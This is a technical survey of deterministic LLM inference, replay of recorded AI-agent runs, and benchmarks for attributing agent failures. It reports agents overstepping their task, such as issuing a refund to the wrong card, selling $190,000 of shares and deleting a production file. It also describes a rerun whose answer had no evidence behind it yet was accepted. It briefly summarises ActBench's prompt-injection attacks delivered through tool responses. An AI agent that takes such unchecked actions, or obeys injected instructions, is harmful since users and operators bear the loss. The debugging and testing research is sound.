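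Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. The wording of its responses changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, yet overall accuracy stayed at about 94%. An average score can therefore hide changes that matter a great deal to one user. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests to use tools and found that changing the batch altered the model's function call in two. If a refund agent's call changed in this way, the refund could go to a different card.

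### Fixing the order of addition

The lab solved this by writing kernels that add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. Three kinds of operation in the model need it because they add up long lists of numbers.

Normalisation uses the sum of the squares of the numbers that represent a token to rescale them. The batch-invariant kernel always gives a token's whole list of numbers to one core. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, whereas a faster kernel would split each list among several cores.

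In matrix multiplication, every number in the result is a sum of products. The kernel divides the result into tiles and has one core compute each tile from start to finish. For small batches, standard libraries either split the sums across cores, a technique called split-K, or switch to chip instructions that add in another order. The lab used a single configuration for all sizes, which was about 20% slower than the standard library.

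Attention sums information from all the earlier tokens, which the server keeps in a cache. The model generates only one token at a time, so the kernel must split this sum into pieces to keep the chip busy. A standard kernel varies the number of pieces with the load and might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250. The lab instead fixed the piece size at 256, so 1,000 tokens are always divided into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

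The new kernel also puts new tokens into the cache before it starts adding. Otherwise, with blocks of 32, a request with 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones would need five blocks, while the same 128 tokens processed together would need four. The order of addition would then depend on how many tokens were already cached.

### What counts as deterministic

vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models, soon added modes based on batch-invariant kernels. But servers also split long prompts into chunks, and they reuse cached work when two prompts begin the same way. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore define determinism for the whole system.

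In their definition, W is the configuration: the model's weights, the number formats and every detail of the hardware and software that affects the values. For each token it produces, the system outputs a pair (ℓ, y), where ℓ is the full set of logits and y is the chosen token. For a run T of the server, viewᵣ(T) is the sequence of pairs belonging to request r, without timing or other users' requests. The system is deterministic if the following holds for any two runs T₁ and T₂ under the same W, and any two new requests r₁ and r₂ with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state:

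viewᵣ₁(T₁) ⪯ viewᵣ₂(T₂) or viewᵣ₂(T₂) ⪯ viewᵣ₁(T₁)

The symbol ⪯ means "is the beginning of". One run may stop earlier than the other, so the two outputs must be identical for as long as both continue. The definition also covers temperatures above zero, because the sampler state includes the random seed. The definition is stricter than comparing text, because every bit of every logit has to match.

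Qin and colleagues tested the production modes in four ways. They ran prompts alone and in batches, split into chunks of different sizes, and with and without cached work. They also compared the logits from generating a text with those from reading the same text as a prompt. Both programs can use either of two attention kernels, FlashAttention-3 (FA3) or Triton. The table shows how many comparisons matched.

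| System and attention kernel | Model | Batches (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Generating or reading (of 384) | Cache (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM invariant, FA3 or Triton | Llama 3.1-8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, FA3 | Llama 3.1-8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | Llama 3.1-8B | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| vLLM invariant, FA3 | Gemma3-4B | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
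| vLLM invariant, Triton | Gemma3-4B | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang deterministic, FA3 | Gemma3-4B | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | Gemma3-4B | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | Both | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

An engineer who tested either program only on Llama with FA3 would not have foreseen the results on Gemma. Some of Gemma's layers attend only to a limited window of earlier tokens. FA3 decides whether to enforce that window from the length of the longest text in the batch, and this decision also changes how it divides the sums, so another user's long prompt can still affect the result. Qin and colleagues say the mismatches may reflect the limited scope of these modes rather than bugs. That seems fair for chunks and caches, but less so for batches, since vLLM's mode is named after batch invariance.

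Vosti, their own serving program, chooses its kernels and their settings once, before any requests arrive, and reuses cached work only after checking that the earlier tokens are exactly the same. Its outputs matched in all 784 comparisons on each of seven models, 5,488 in total. A computer-checked proof shows that scheduling and caching never change what a request's kernels receive, and that those kernels then give the same result. The proof relies on the compiler and the chip behaving as assumed.

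### The price of identical outputs

In the lab's own test, vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant kernels. An improved attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds.

Gond and colleagues measured how throughput changes when only one user needs determinism. With 11 ordinary requests, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required identical outputs, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, including the ten requests from users who hadn't asked for determinism. Throughput fell to 415 tokens per second, a loss the researchers put at 56%.

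LLM-42 instead generates tokens the fast way but holds them back until it has checked them. To check them, it runs the model again over a window with a fixed number of tokens, so the kernels always add in the same order. The server releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it uses the token from the check, discards the generated tokens after it and continues from there. It also overwrites the cache with values from the check, because small differences left in the cache could change a later token. Checking is fast because the model can process a whole window of known tokens at once. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. However, its checks briefly pause every request on the server, and it can't yet reuse cached work between requests.

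CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues built, relies on a weaker property than batch invariance. With most standard kernels, a request's result doesn't depend on its position in the batch as long as the batch size stays the same. Formally, Fₙ(PX) = P Fₙ(X), where Fₙ is a kernel for n requests, X is the batch and P is any reordering. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then always generates tokens in a batch of 256, filling empty places with dummy entries. Its throughput was 15–324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which had lost up to 74% of normal throughput. The padding wastes computation when traffic is light. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 places.

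Speed comparisons between rival systems depend heavily on the test conditions. When every request needed determinism, Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one of their offline workloads. Zhao and colleagues found LLM-42 slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode in a test with many simultaneous requests. Qi and colleagues report that a CoRun-style system took over three times as long as their own, but they gave it only four requests at a time, when padding is most wasteful.

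*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes faster batch-invariant kernels. The attention kernel has two versions. One processes each sequence on a single group of cores, and the other spreads a sequence over several groups when part of the chip would otherwise be idle. Both add numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them and still get bit-for-bit identical outputs. The company also replaced the standard matrix library and mostly stopped using split-K. It calls the remaining overhead for attention negligible.

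Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, came out in November 2026 and suggests that the slowdown from making outputs identical may soon be small. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but outputs still vary because the software chooses between kernels based on the batch. Detent holds constant the few values that affect this choice. Its latency was 1.04–1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, though the worst of those figures came from overloaded servers. The operator has to tune Detent for the expected traffic, and one test took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for another kind.

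### Who gains and who pays

Identical outputs help most directly with debugging. If rerunning a prompt always gives the same output, an engineer can change one line of the prompt and know that any difference in the output came from that line. However, the engineer can't measure a failure rate by repeating the same run. If the engineer in the refund example sends Anne's message 149 times with the same seed, the result will be the same all 149 times. To find out how often the agent picks the wrong Keller, the engineer has to vary the seed or the message.

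The deterministic mode also has to be on when the failure happens. The output of an ordinary run depends on a batch that nobody recorded, so switching on determinism afterwards gives a repeatable answer, but it may not be the answer Anne got.

Auditors want to check that a provider ran the model it claims to have run. *EigenAI* (2026), a vendor's paper, proposes rerunning requests and comparing the outputs. It argues that even one bit of drift would make honest differences indistinguishable from cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) shows that requiring an exact match is too strict. Its method compares a provider's tokens with those from a trusted copy of the model that uses the same random seed, and tolerates small numerical differences. Within 300 tokens, it almost perfectly detected a provider that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. Both methods need a copy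 of the model, so Claude's users couldn't have used them to check their suspicions without Anthropic's cooperation.

Identical outputs help people who train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored answers. Training often uses one program to generate the answers and another to compute how likely the model was to give them. If the two programs round numbers differently, training uses slightly wrong probabilities. In a run by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Making the two programs agree bit for bit prevented this, but so did a standard statistical correction.

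Operators pay for the extra computing, and users wait longer, even those who never need to repeat an answer. LLM-42 makes determinism optional for each request, so more of the burden falls on those who want it. This suits planned tests and audits better than accidents, because Anne had no reason to request determinism for the refund.

### Reliably wrong, and only under fixed conditions

A deterministic system can give the same wrong answer every time. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that returned zero for every logit would satisfy their definition. Anthropic's compiler bug would have been much easier to find if it had dropped the right token on every run, but the answers would have been no better.

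The guarantee also covers only one configuration. Changing the chip, compiler, number format or number of chips can change the order of addition. Vosti runs on a single chip, but the largest models need many.

Determinism also doesn't help if an agent's tools or searches now return different results, because the model then receives a different prompt. Once a company retires a model, outsiders without the weights can't run it. Exact replay from a recording avoids both problems.

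## Replaying recorded failures of AI agents

Programmers recorded and replayed ordinary software long before language models could use tools. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) describes RR, a tool that does this on standard Linux computers with little slowdown. The general method is to save every input a program can't compute for itself, then run the program again on those inputs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this method to agents. It treats the model's output as the one input that nobody can regenerate, so it saves that output.

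As the refund example showed, a recording is little help once a changed agent departs from it. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restored coding agents partway through their runs and let a different model take over. After an early switch, only 3–8% of the remaining steps in the old log still applied. Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from the new model's own logged runs. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where the predicted or actual result was a success.

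Developers use the word "replay" loosely. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, it means going back to a saved checkpoint and calling the models and tools again from there. LangChain's documentation page *use time travel* warns that these repeated calls may return different results.

### How SymTrace rebuilds a run

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SymTrace, a tool for multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents with different roles work on a shared task and send each other messages. While the system runs, SymTrace intercepts each request to a model or tool, lets it through, and saves the request, its result and where the request came in the order of events. It also saves the task, the starting state, the configuration and a graph of which events depended on which.

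To replay the run, SymTrace restarts the real system from the beginning. When an agent makes its first request, SymTrace compares it with the first record. If the position and content match, it returns the saved result without calling the model or tool, and the system carries on to its next request. If they don't match, SymTrace stops and reports where the run departed from the record. At a step chosen in advance, SymTrace adds a corrective instruction to the request and sends it to the real model, and all later model and tool calls are also live.

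In the refund example, the engineer could replay the search that returned the two Kellers and stop just before the model chose between them. The engineer could then add an instruction to check the order number and have the model choose again from the same two rows. Any refund it issued would be real unless the engineer used a test copy of the payment system.

Luan and colleagues guarantee the rebuilt part of the run only under four conditions:

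1. The task, starting state, code and configuration are the same as in the recorded run.
2. Given the same state, input and recorded result, the system's own code always does the same thing next.
3. The recording includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the system's state.
4. SymTrace returns a saved result only after checking the position and content of the request, and it checks each rebuilt step against the original by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data.

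Returning a saved result during a replay does not repeat the original action's effects in the outside world. If an agent created an order early in the recorded run, the replay returns the saved confirmation but creates no order, so a later step that looks for the order live will not find it. The engineer also has to restore the outside service to the state it had at that point in the run, or choose a failure that doesn't depend on such a change.

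### Reproducing 536 failures

Luan and colleagues took 200 web tasks from two benchmarks. The tasks included answering questions, finding information and changing the contents of a site. Three multi-agent frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, attempted each task once, all using the same DeepSeek model at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, and these form the SymFail dataset. Three people independently marked the type of each failure and the earliest step at which someone could have corrected the error behind it. A fourth person then made the final decision. The first three had all picked the same step in 74% of cases.

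The researchers then ran each failed task three more times from scratch and replayed it three times up to the marked step. They used a language model to judge whether the same failure happened again.

| | Plain rerun | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reproduced the failure | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Failures reproduced in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

The two replay figures together imply that at least 509 of the 536 failures recurred at least once in three replays. An engineer who replays a failure a few times will therefore usually see it again.

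Replay did not reproduce every failure, although the rebuilt part matched the record in every attempt. That part was usually short. In the 381 cases with only two or three steps before the marked one, replay beat rerunning by 9.8 percentage points. With at least nine steps to reuse, the advantage was 25.7 points. The model and tools ran live from the marked step on, so their outputs could differ from the record. Three replays of one task gave three different unsupported answers. In another task, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the replay's request under its rate limit. The judge also made mistakes. The researchers checked 72 of its verdicts and found five clear errors. In all five, the judge had called a genuine reproduction a different failure, so the true reproduction rates are probably a little higher.

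### Repair or luck

An engineer who changes an agent, runs the task again and gets a good result may only have been lucky. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each under the same configuration. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

A rerun can also produce the right answer without fixing the fault. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the web pages they had extracted did not contain the weather observations. In one rerun, they still answered 30%, which the benchmark accepted, but they admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns.

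The researchers compared six ways of repairing the 536 failures. Three restarted the whole task up to three times. The other three were allowed a single attempt, using SymTrace to replay the run up to a particular step and continue from there with an added instruction.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart with no feedback | 3 | 6.90% |
| Restart and reflect on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
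| Restart with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay to a suspicious step and describe the symptom | 1 | 20.15% |
| Replay to a random step with general advice | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last step with general advice | 1 | 1.31% |

SymTrace uses fixed rules to find steps with suspicious symptoms, such as repeating an action that has already failed or answering without evidence from a tool that the task required. A language model confirms or rejects each suspicion without access to the correct answer. SymTrace then replays the run to the suspicious step and adds a note that names the symptom and the evidence for it.

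Reflection and criticism did no better than trying again, which suggests that restarts mostly succeed because the new run happens to go differently. The targeted method did much better than replaying to a random step, so replay alone doesn't explain its success. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the chosen step from that of the note's content, and it never replays to the suspicious step and continues without a note. Canale and Soulis (2026) include that kind of control in *ReplayRCA* and call it a placebo. They restore the run, repeat the agent's original action and subtract the resulting success rate from that of the correction. When they repeated the original action at random steps in simulated office tasks, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded without any correction. Luck probably explains less of the result on SymFail, where replaying to a random step and giving general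 advice succeeded only 3.73% of the time.

The restarts may also have been weaker than they sound. If every unrepaired case used its three attempts, there were at least 1,534 restarts with no feedback, but Luan and colleagues count only 1,021 model calls for them. Several agents working through a web task should need more than one call per attempt. Either the log is missing calls or many restarts ended almost at once, perhaps because the prompt told the agents to return only a final answer and a short note about evidence. The targeted method's advantage over a serious second attempt could therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

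In 32% of the plain reruns, the recorded failure did not recur even though nobody had repaired anything, so a vendor who wants to close a ticket cannot prove a repair just by showing that the failure is gone. Most of those runs probably failed in some other way, since so few restarts succeeded. A customer such as the kitchen shop should therefore ask whether the recorded failure is gone, whether the agent now does the task, and how often it does.

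### Turning an incident into a permanent test

Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, keeps a recorded failure as a test for later versions of the software. It numbers the recorded steps, so the third model call in a loop has its own record. The developer chooses which steps run new code, and Chronicle returns the recorded results for all the others. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay.

One of the benchmark's six incidents is a request to sell about $1,000 of shares. The tool treated the dollar amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In the test, Chronicle returns the model's recorded request, so the same faulty order reaches the new tool, which runs live. The test passes if the tool refuses the order. The team stores the recording and the test with its code and runs the test after every change. The six tests take 3.6 milliseconds in total and need no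 model calls, because the benchmark simulates its models. The other five incidents are an oversized refund, an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payment to a substituted account and a deleted production file.

Developers often test software by replacing every outside call with a canned result. When Chawla and Koul tried this on the same incidents, the old and corrected tools both failed the tests, because neither tool ever ran. Those tests also caught none of the 192 faults planted in the corrected tools, while Chronicle's tests caught 51. Of the 141 faults that Chronicle's tests missed, 110 were undetectable by any test made from these recordings. The other 31 changed details the tests are designed to ignore, such as a status label. None of the missed faults let the recorded unsafe action through.

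The tests are narrow, though. The correction for the oversized refund is a fixed limit on the amount, which stops a refund as large as an order number. But Anne's £64 refund would pass under any sensible limit and still go to Andrew's card. The incidents are also only three steps long, with no loops or retries. Chronicle stops if the new code reaches a recorded step more or fewer times than before, so the team knows to make a new recording. It doesn't detect the same calls happening in a different order, but SymTrace's check of position and content would.

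### Identical snapshots that diverged

An engineer can save a snapshot of the agent's environment partway through a run and restore it later, instead of replaying the run from the start. Engineers commonly check the restored copy by comparing its hash with the original's. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested whether this check is enough, using a benchmark whose tools fail at random at a rate of 5% or 20%. A fixed script chose the actions, so no model could cause variation.

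In one experiment, snapshots of 24 states were restored and the resulting runs were compared with the live run. Although the snapshots had identical hashes and the restored processes used the same random seed, the restored runs diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

The cause was that the snapshot had not saved the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. A seed determines this sequence, and the program works through it in order. If the live run has used 30 numbers when the engineer takes the snapshot, it continues with the 31st, but the restored process starts again at the first, so different tools fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the live run at both rates. Re-executing the recorded steps from the start also worked, because this uses up the same random numbers.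 SymTrace would not use up the numbers drawn inside a tool, because it returns the tool's saved result without running the tool.

Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the error. Comparing final grades would not have revealed it either, because the script retried each failed call until it worked, and the grade always matched the live run's. A real agent might react to a failed call by trying something else, but the experiment did not measure that.

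### The replay certificate

When researchers claim that something in an agent's history caused it to fail, Pakhomov and Nijkamp want them to support the claim with an experiment that restores the run and changes that part of the history. They also ask for a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run when nothing has been changed. The reference has to be the live run or a separate rebuild of it, since copies of one snapshot can share the same error. They want researchers to set the required rate in advance and count failed restorations.

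How closely restored runs must match real ones depends on the claim. To show what would have happened in Anne's particular run, the engineer needs restored runs that match the original step for step, with the same random numbers. To show that a change lowers the rate of wrong refunds, the engineer only needs many restored runs and many live runs to give similar results, within a margin fixed beforehand. Matching every step may be impossible if another company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and none of the four repeats they could compare gave the same response. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeats gave the same response.

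They found no certificate of this kind in the earlier agent studies they examined. One of these, *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), tested what happens when an agent continues from a summary of its history. The study rebuilt runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and continued each from the same point with either the fuller history or the summary. The summary led to about 0.11 more blocked or failed actions at the first step. The study checked the hash of the instructions for rebuilding each state, but not the state itself, so nobody has measured whether the two versions started from the same place.

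Some other studies report that replays matched the original runs, though they measured different things. Gonuguntla re-executed recorded commands, and in 707 of 708 restored runs every command returned its original success or error code. Gonuguntla also continued runs with the original model as a control. For one of the two models, more than 90% of these controls departed from the original run, so anyone comparing a run switched to another model with the log alone would have mistaken ordinary variation for an effect of the switch. *StatePortal* (2026), a system for testing interactive software, reports that 98.90% of 1,361 replays gave the original verdict. This suggests that verdicts are reproducible, but the runs may still have differed, as they did in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment even though the final results agreed. *SecondChance* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, which checks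 recorded tool outputs, database values and hashes before the model may act.

### What has to match

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much the choice of check matters. They re-ran the recorded code, without a model, from all 71 failures in an archive of 147 AppWorld runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o. In one set-up they set the random seed only at the start, and in the other they also reset the random generator before every step. They ran each case twice in each set-up, 284 replays in all, and counted a case only if both replays matched the archive.

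| What had to match | Seed set once | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

The remaining case did not finish within the time limit. Most of the gap in the top row came from login tokens, whose expiry times are random and appeared in the printed output. Twenty-four of the runs that failed the strictest check on this output had the right database changes and verdict. Four other runs had the right output and verdict but different data in the simulated phone. A party that says it has replayed a failure could therefore mean that the output, the data or just the verdict matched, and a vendor that wants a high success rate has a reason to report only the verdict.

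Even a replay that passed the strictest check could end in a different state from the original run. One archived run logged in 20 times and received the same token each time. With the seed set once, the replay received 20 different tokens, but it passed every check because the program printed only the first. Liu and Lu then added commands that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one. In the replay with 20 tokens, the app still accepted the first token and added a row to the playlist data. In the replay with the generator reset, logging out had cancelled the only token, so the app refused the request. An engineer testing a repair from that point would get different results from the two replays, although both had passed.

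The timing of the check can also produce false mismatches. In some cases, running AppWorld's evaluator made the export tool read from a different database. If Liu and Lu had compared the data after evaluation, the top row would have fallen from 42 and 68 to 35 and 58, although the original data had not changed. Exporting from the original database records corrected all ten affected cases in the set-up that reset the generator.

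## Finding the step that made an agent fail

A replay tool can return to any step of a failed run and try a correction there, but someone first has to choose the step. Reading a long trace by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to find the step. The Who&When benchmark introduced this task in 2025. It contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best method picked the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

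### How accurate models are now

Newer models are better at finding the faulty step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on logs from Who&When.

| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
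| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29, so a random guess would find the step that caused the failure roughly 11% of the time on short runs and 3% on long ones. All five models do much better than that, but on long runs they still name the wrong step more than half the time. The gaps between their scores are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The scores on long runs all match whole numbers of runs out of 28, so Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by only four runs.

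Zheng and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on seven small open-weight models. When asked directly, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters found at most 14% of the faulty steps in short runs, while a probe on its activations found 48%. They conclude that models hold information about the faulty step that doesn't appear in their answers. That may be right, but the probe was trained on labelled examples and the prompted model wasn't, so part of the gap could come from the probe learning where annotators tend to place the mistake. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, found only limited separation between faulty steps and others in a model's raw internal states, and trained a separate encoder to bring out the difference.

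A good reader also needs a complete trace. Who&When's logs record what each agent wrote but not what it had been given to read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this gap kept developers from reliably attributing at least 21% of the 184 failures in Who&When. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs with the inputs, outputs and settings included. A model that could search these traces found the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%, or 33.3% when it could also rerun the system from suspected steps. Without the inputs and settings, it found the step only 17% of the time. The models tested were no newer than 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. But someone outside the company who has only the agent's messages still lacks the inputs and settings.

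*Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When, creates failures with a known faulty step instead of asking people to find it. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then injects an error, which produced 12,326 failed runs. *AgenTracer* had earlier used replay and fault injection to train a small model that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%. However, *Who&When Pro* argues that regenerating the whole run, as *AgenTracer* does, lets the steps before the injected fault change too. Injected errors also may not resemble the mistakes agents make unprompted.

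### What makes a step decisive

Benchmarks also define the target step differently. Who&When uses the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, while TraceElephant uses the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable.

The earliest step to fix and the point of no return can be different. The refund agent searched by surname, chose the upper of two rows, issued the refund and told Anne it was on its way. If searching by surname was a mistake, that is the earliest step to fix, because searching by order number would have returned only one customer. If it was a reasonable way to start, the earliest step to fix is the choice of row. The agent could still have checked the order until it issued the refund, so issuing it is the point of no return, unless the shop can cancel a card refund on the same day.

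Chen and colleagues add a rule that takes each agent's duties into account when assigning blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact and, two steps later, another agent whose job is to check facts lets it through. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the run was recoverable until the checker missed the error. Under the earliest-fix definition, the agent that invented the fact is to blame.

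Both definitions also assume that outcomes are more certain than they are with real agents. A correct action might save the run six times in ten, and a run that seems certain to fail occasionally recovers, so an engineer has to decide what success rate counts as saving the run and what failure rate counts as inevitable failure.

People who share a definition still disagree about cases. TraceElephant's annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of Who&When's harder cases and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents were at fault together. For example, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click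 a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. (Some cases had more than one of these problems.)

GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so low scores on these benchmarks are partly due to uncertain labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that accepts several experts' attributions for the same failure. It argues that most of the earlier pessimism about language models came from benchmarks that allowed only one root cause. That explanation seems too generous to the models on long runs, since GPT-5 still disagreed with the label in almost half of the clear cases.

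### Why a transcript shows only correlation

A finished trace shows what happened before the failure, but not what would have happened if a step had been different. A step that looks odd in a failed run may be just as common in successful runs. For example, Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a catalogue of agent failures whose creators report that faulty verification is also frequent in successful runs.

ActBench is a collection of 24,000 agent runs that tests whether harmful instructions reach an agent and make it act unsafely. Its data can't show whether attacks through online services or through local files are more dangerous. Among the runs that could be classified, responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but the benchmark's makers had also placed the instructions in those responses in 84.6% of the tasks. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, the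 odds of success through a service were 1.15 times those through local files, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 2.02.

A reader who understands nothing about the run can also score well against the labels. Canale and Soulis cite Naagarajan and Streif's finding that always naming the last step was correct 67–96% of the time on the test sets they examined. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, this method did little better than chance.

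Replay can directly test whether a suspected step contributed to a failure. The step made a difference if changing it alone lowers the failure rate by more than repeating the original action does. Few researchers have done this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found only one paper that restored a run partway through and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

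### Redrawing one step

*Causal Agent Replay* generalizes this test by treating a run as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on earlier ones. At step k, the agent's state sₖ contains the entire input to its underlying AI model. The AI model draws an action aₖ from its policy π(·|sₖ), which gives the probability of each possible action in that state. A tool returns a result oₖ, which becomes part of the next state. At the end of the run, a function chosen by the user scores the outcome y between 0 and 1.

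An intervention replaces one variable and leaves the rules for all the others unchanged. At a given step, the tool can force a particular action, replace the result of one of the agent's tool calls, edit the history, or switch to another model from then on. Its basic operation is to redraw the action from the same model in the same state, let the agent run to the end many times, and measure how often the bad outcome returns.

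The difficulty is that the agent also makes all its later choices again. Suppose that the search always returns the same two Kellers and that the model picks the wrong one 2% of the time. In Anne's recorded run, it picked the wrong one. The engineer redraws each step in turn:

| Step redrawn | Wrong refunds afterwards | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "Keller" | 2% | 98 points |
| Choice of the upper row | 2% | 98 points |
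| Call to the refund tool | 100% | 0 points |

The search looks as important as the choice of row, but redrawing it helped only because the model then had to choose again from the same rows. The tool therefore picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that step is the choice of row, after which the agent is committed to paying Andrew. This rule is close to TraceElephant's point of no return, but it uses experiments instead of an annotator. It also does not select the call to the refund tool, which carried out a decision the model had already made.

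The step the rule selects can depend on how many reruns the engineer does. Suppose the agent, when redrafting its last message to Anne, notices the wrong card and reverses the payment 2% of the time. With 20 reruns, the engineer would usually miss this effect, and the rule would select the choice of row. With 500, the effect would be clear and the rule would select the last message, which is a poor place to look for the mistake. An engineer would do better to set a minimum effect size and ignore anything smaller.

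Redrawing also finds only the steps where chance affected the outcome. If the model picked the upper row every time, a redraw would repeat that choice and show no effect, even though picking the other row would have saved the run. To find a consistent mistake like that, the engineer has to force a different action.

### Testing a suspicion by correcting it

Ma and colleagues built DoVer, a tool that makes such corrections automatically. It splits a failed run into separate attempts wherever the agents made a new plan. For each attempt, a language model guesses which step went wrong and rewrites the coordinating agent's plan or instruction at that point. DoVer then restores the run to the suspected step, inserts the new text and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each correction.

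DoVer counts the guess as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. The guess is partly validated if the correction leads to at least one more major milestone without solving the task, and refuted if the agents carry out the correction but get little further. Everything else is inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't carry out the correction.

| Tasks | Corrected attempts | Continuations that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
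|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When web tasks | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When general-assistant tasks | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easier general-assistant tasks | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On a set of mathematics problems with a different agent framework, 49% of continuations succeeded. Two methods in which the model criticised its final answer and tried again solved none of the 26 failed general-assistant tasks from Who&When. Ma and colleagues did not test continuing from the same steps without a correction, so some of the successes may have been luck.

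The test is worth running because it can refute a model's wrong diagnosis before a developer spends time on it. In one task, the model blamed a browsing agent for failing to find a data file that the agent had already opened. When the agent was instructed to open the file, it did so, and the run still failed.

Some inconclusive cases also helped show what needed repair. Improving the coordinating agent's instructions made no difference because the browsing agent couldn't jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer solved three tasks it had previously failed.

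A successful correction shows that changing the run at that point is enough to save it, but the original mistake may have been elsewhere. Canale and Soulis give an example in which two quite different corrections work. An agent handling a late-delivery claim failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models each proposed one replacement action, which Canale and Soulis tested with five continuations, alongside five that repeated the original action. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and seven of those versions succeeded every time, compared with one time in five for the original. Two other models had the agent look up an overlooked order at step 34, which succeeded three times in five, compared with none for the original action. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and all five of its continuations failed, while three of five succeeded with the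 original refund.

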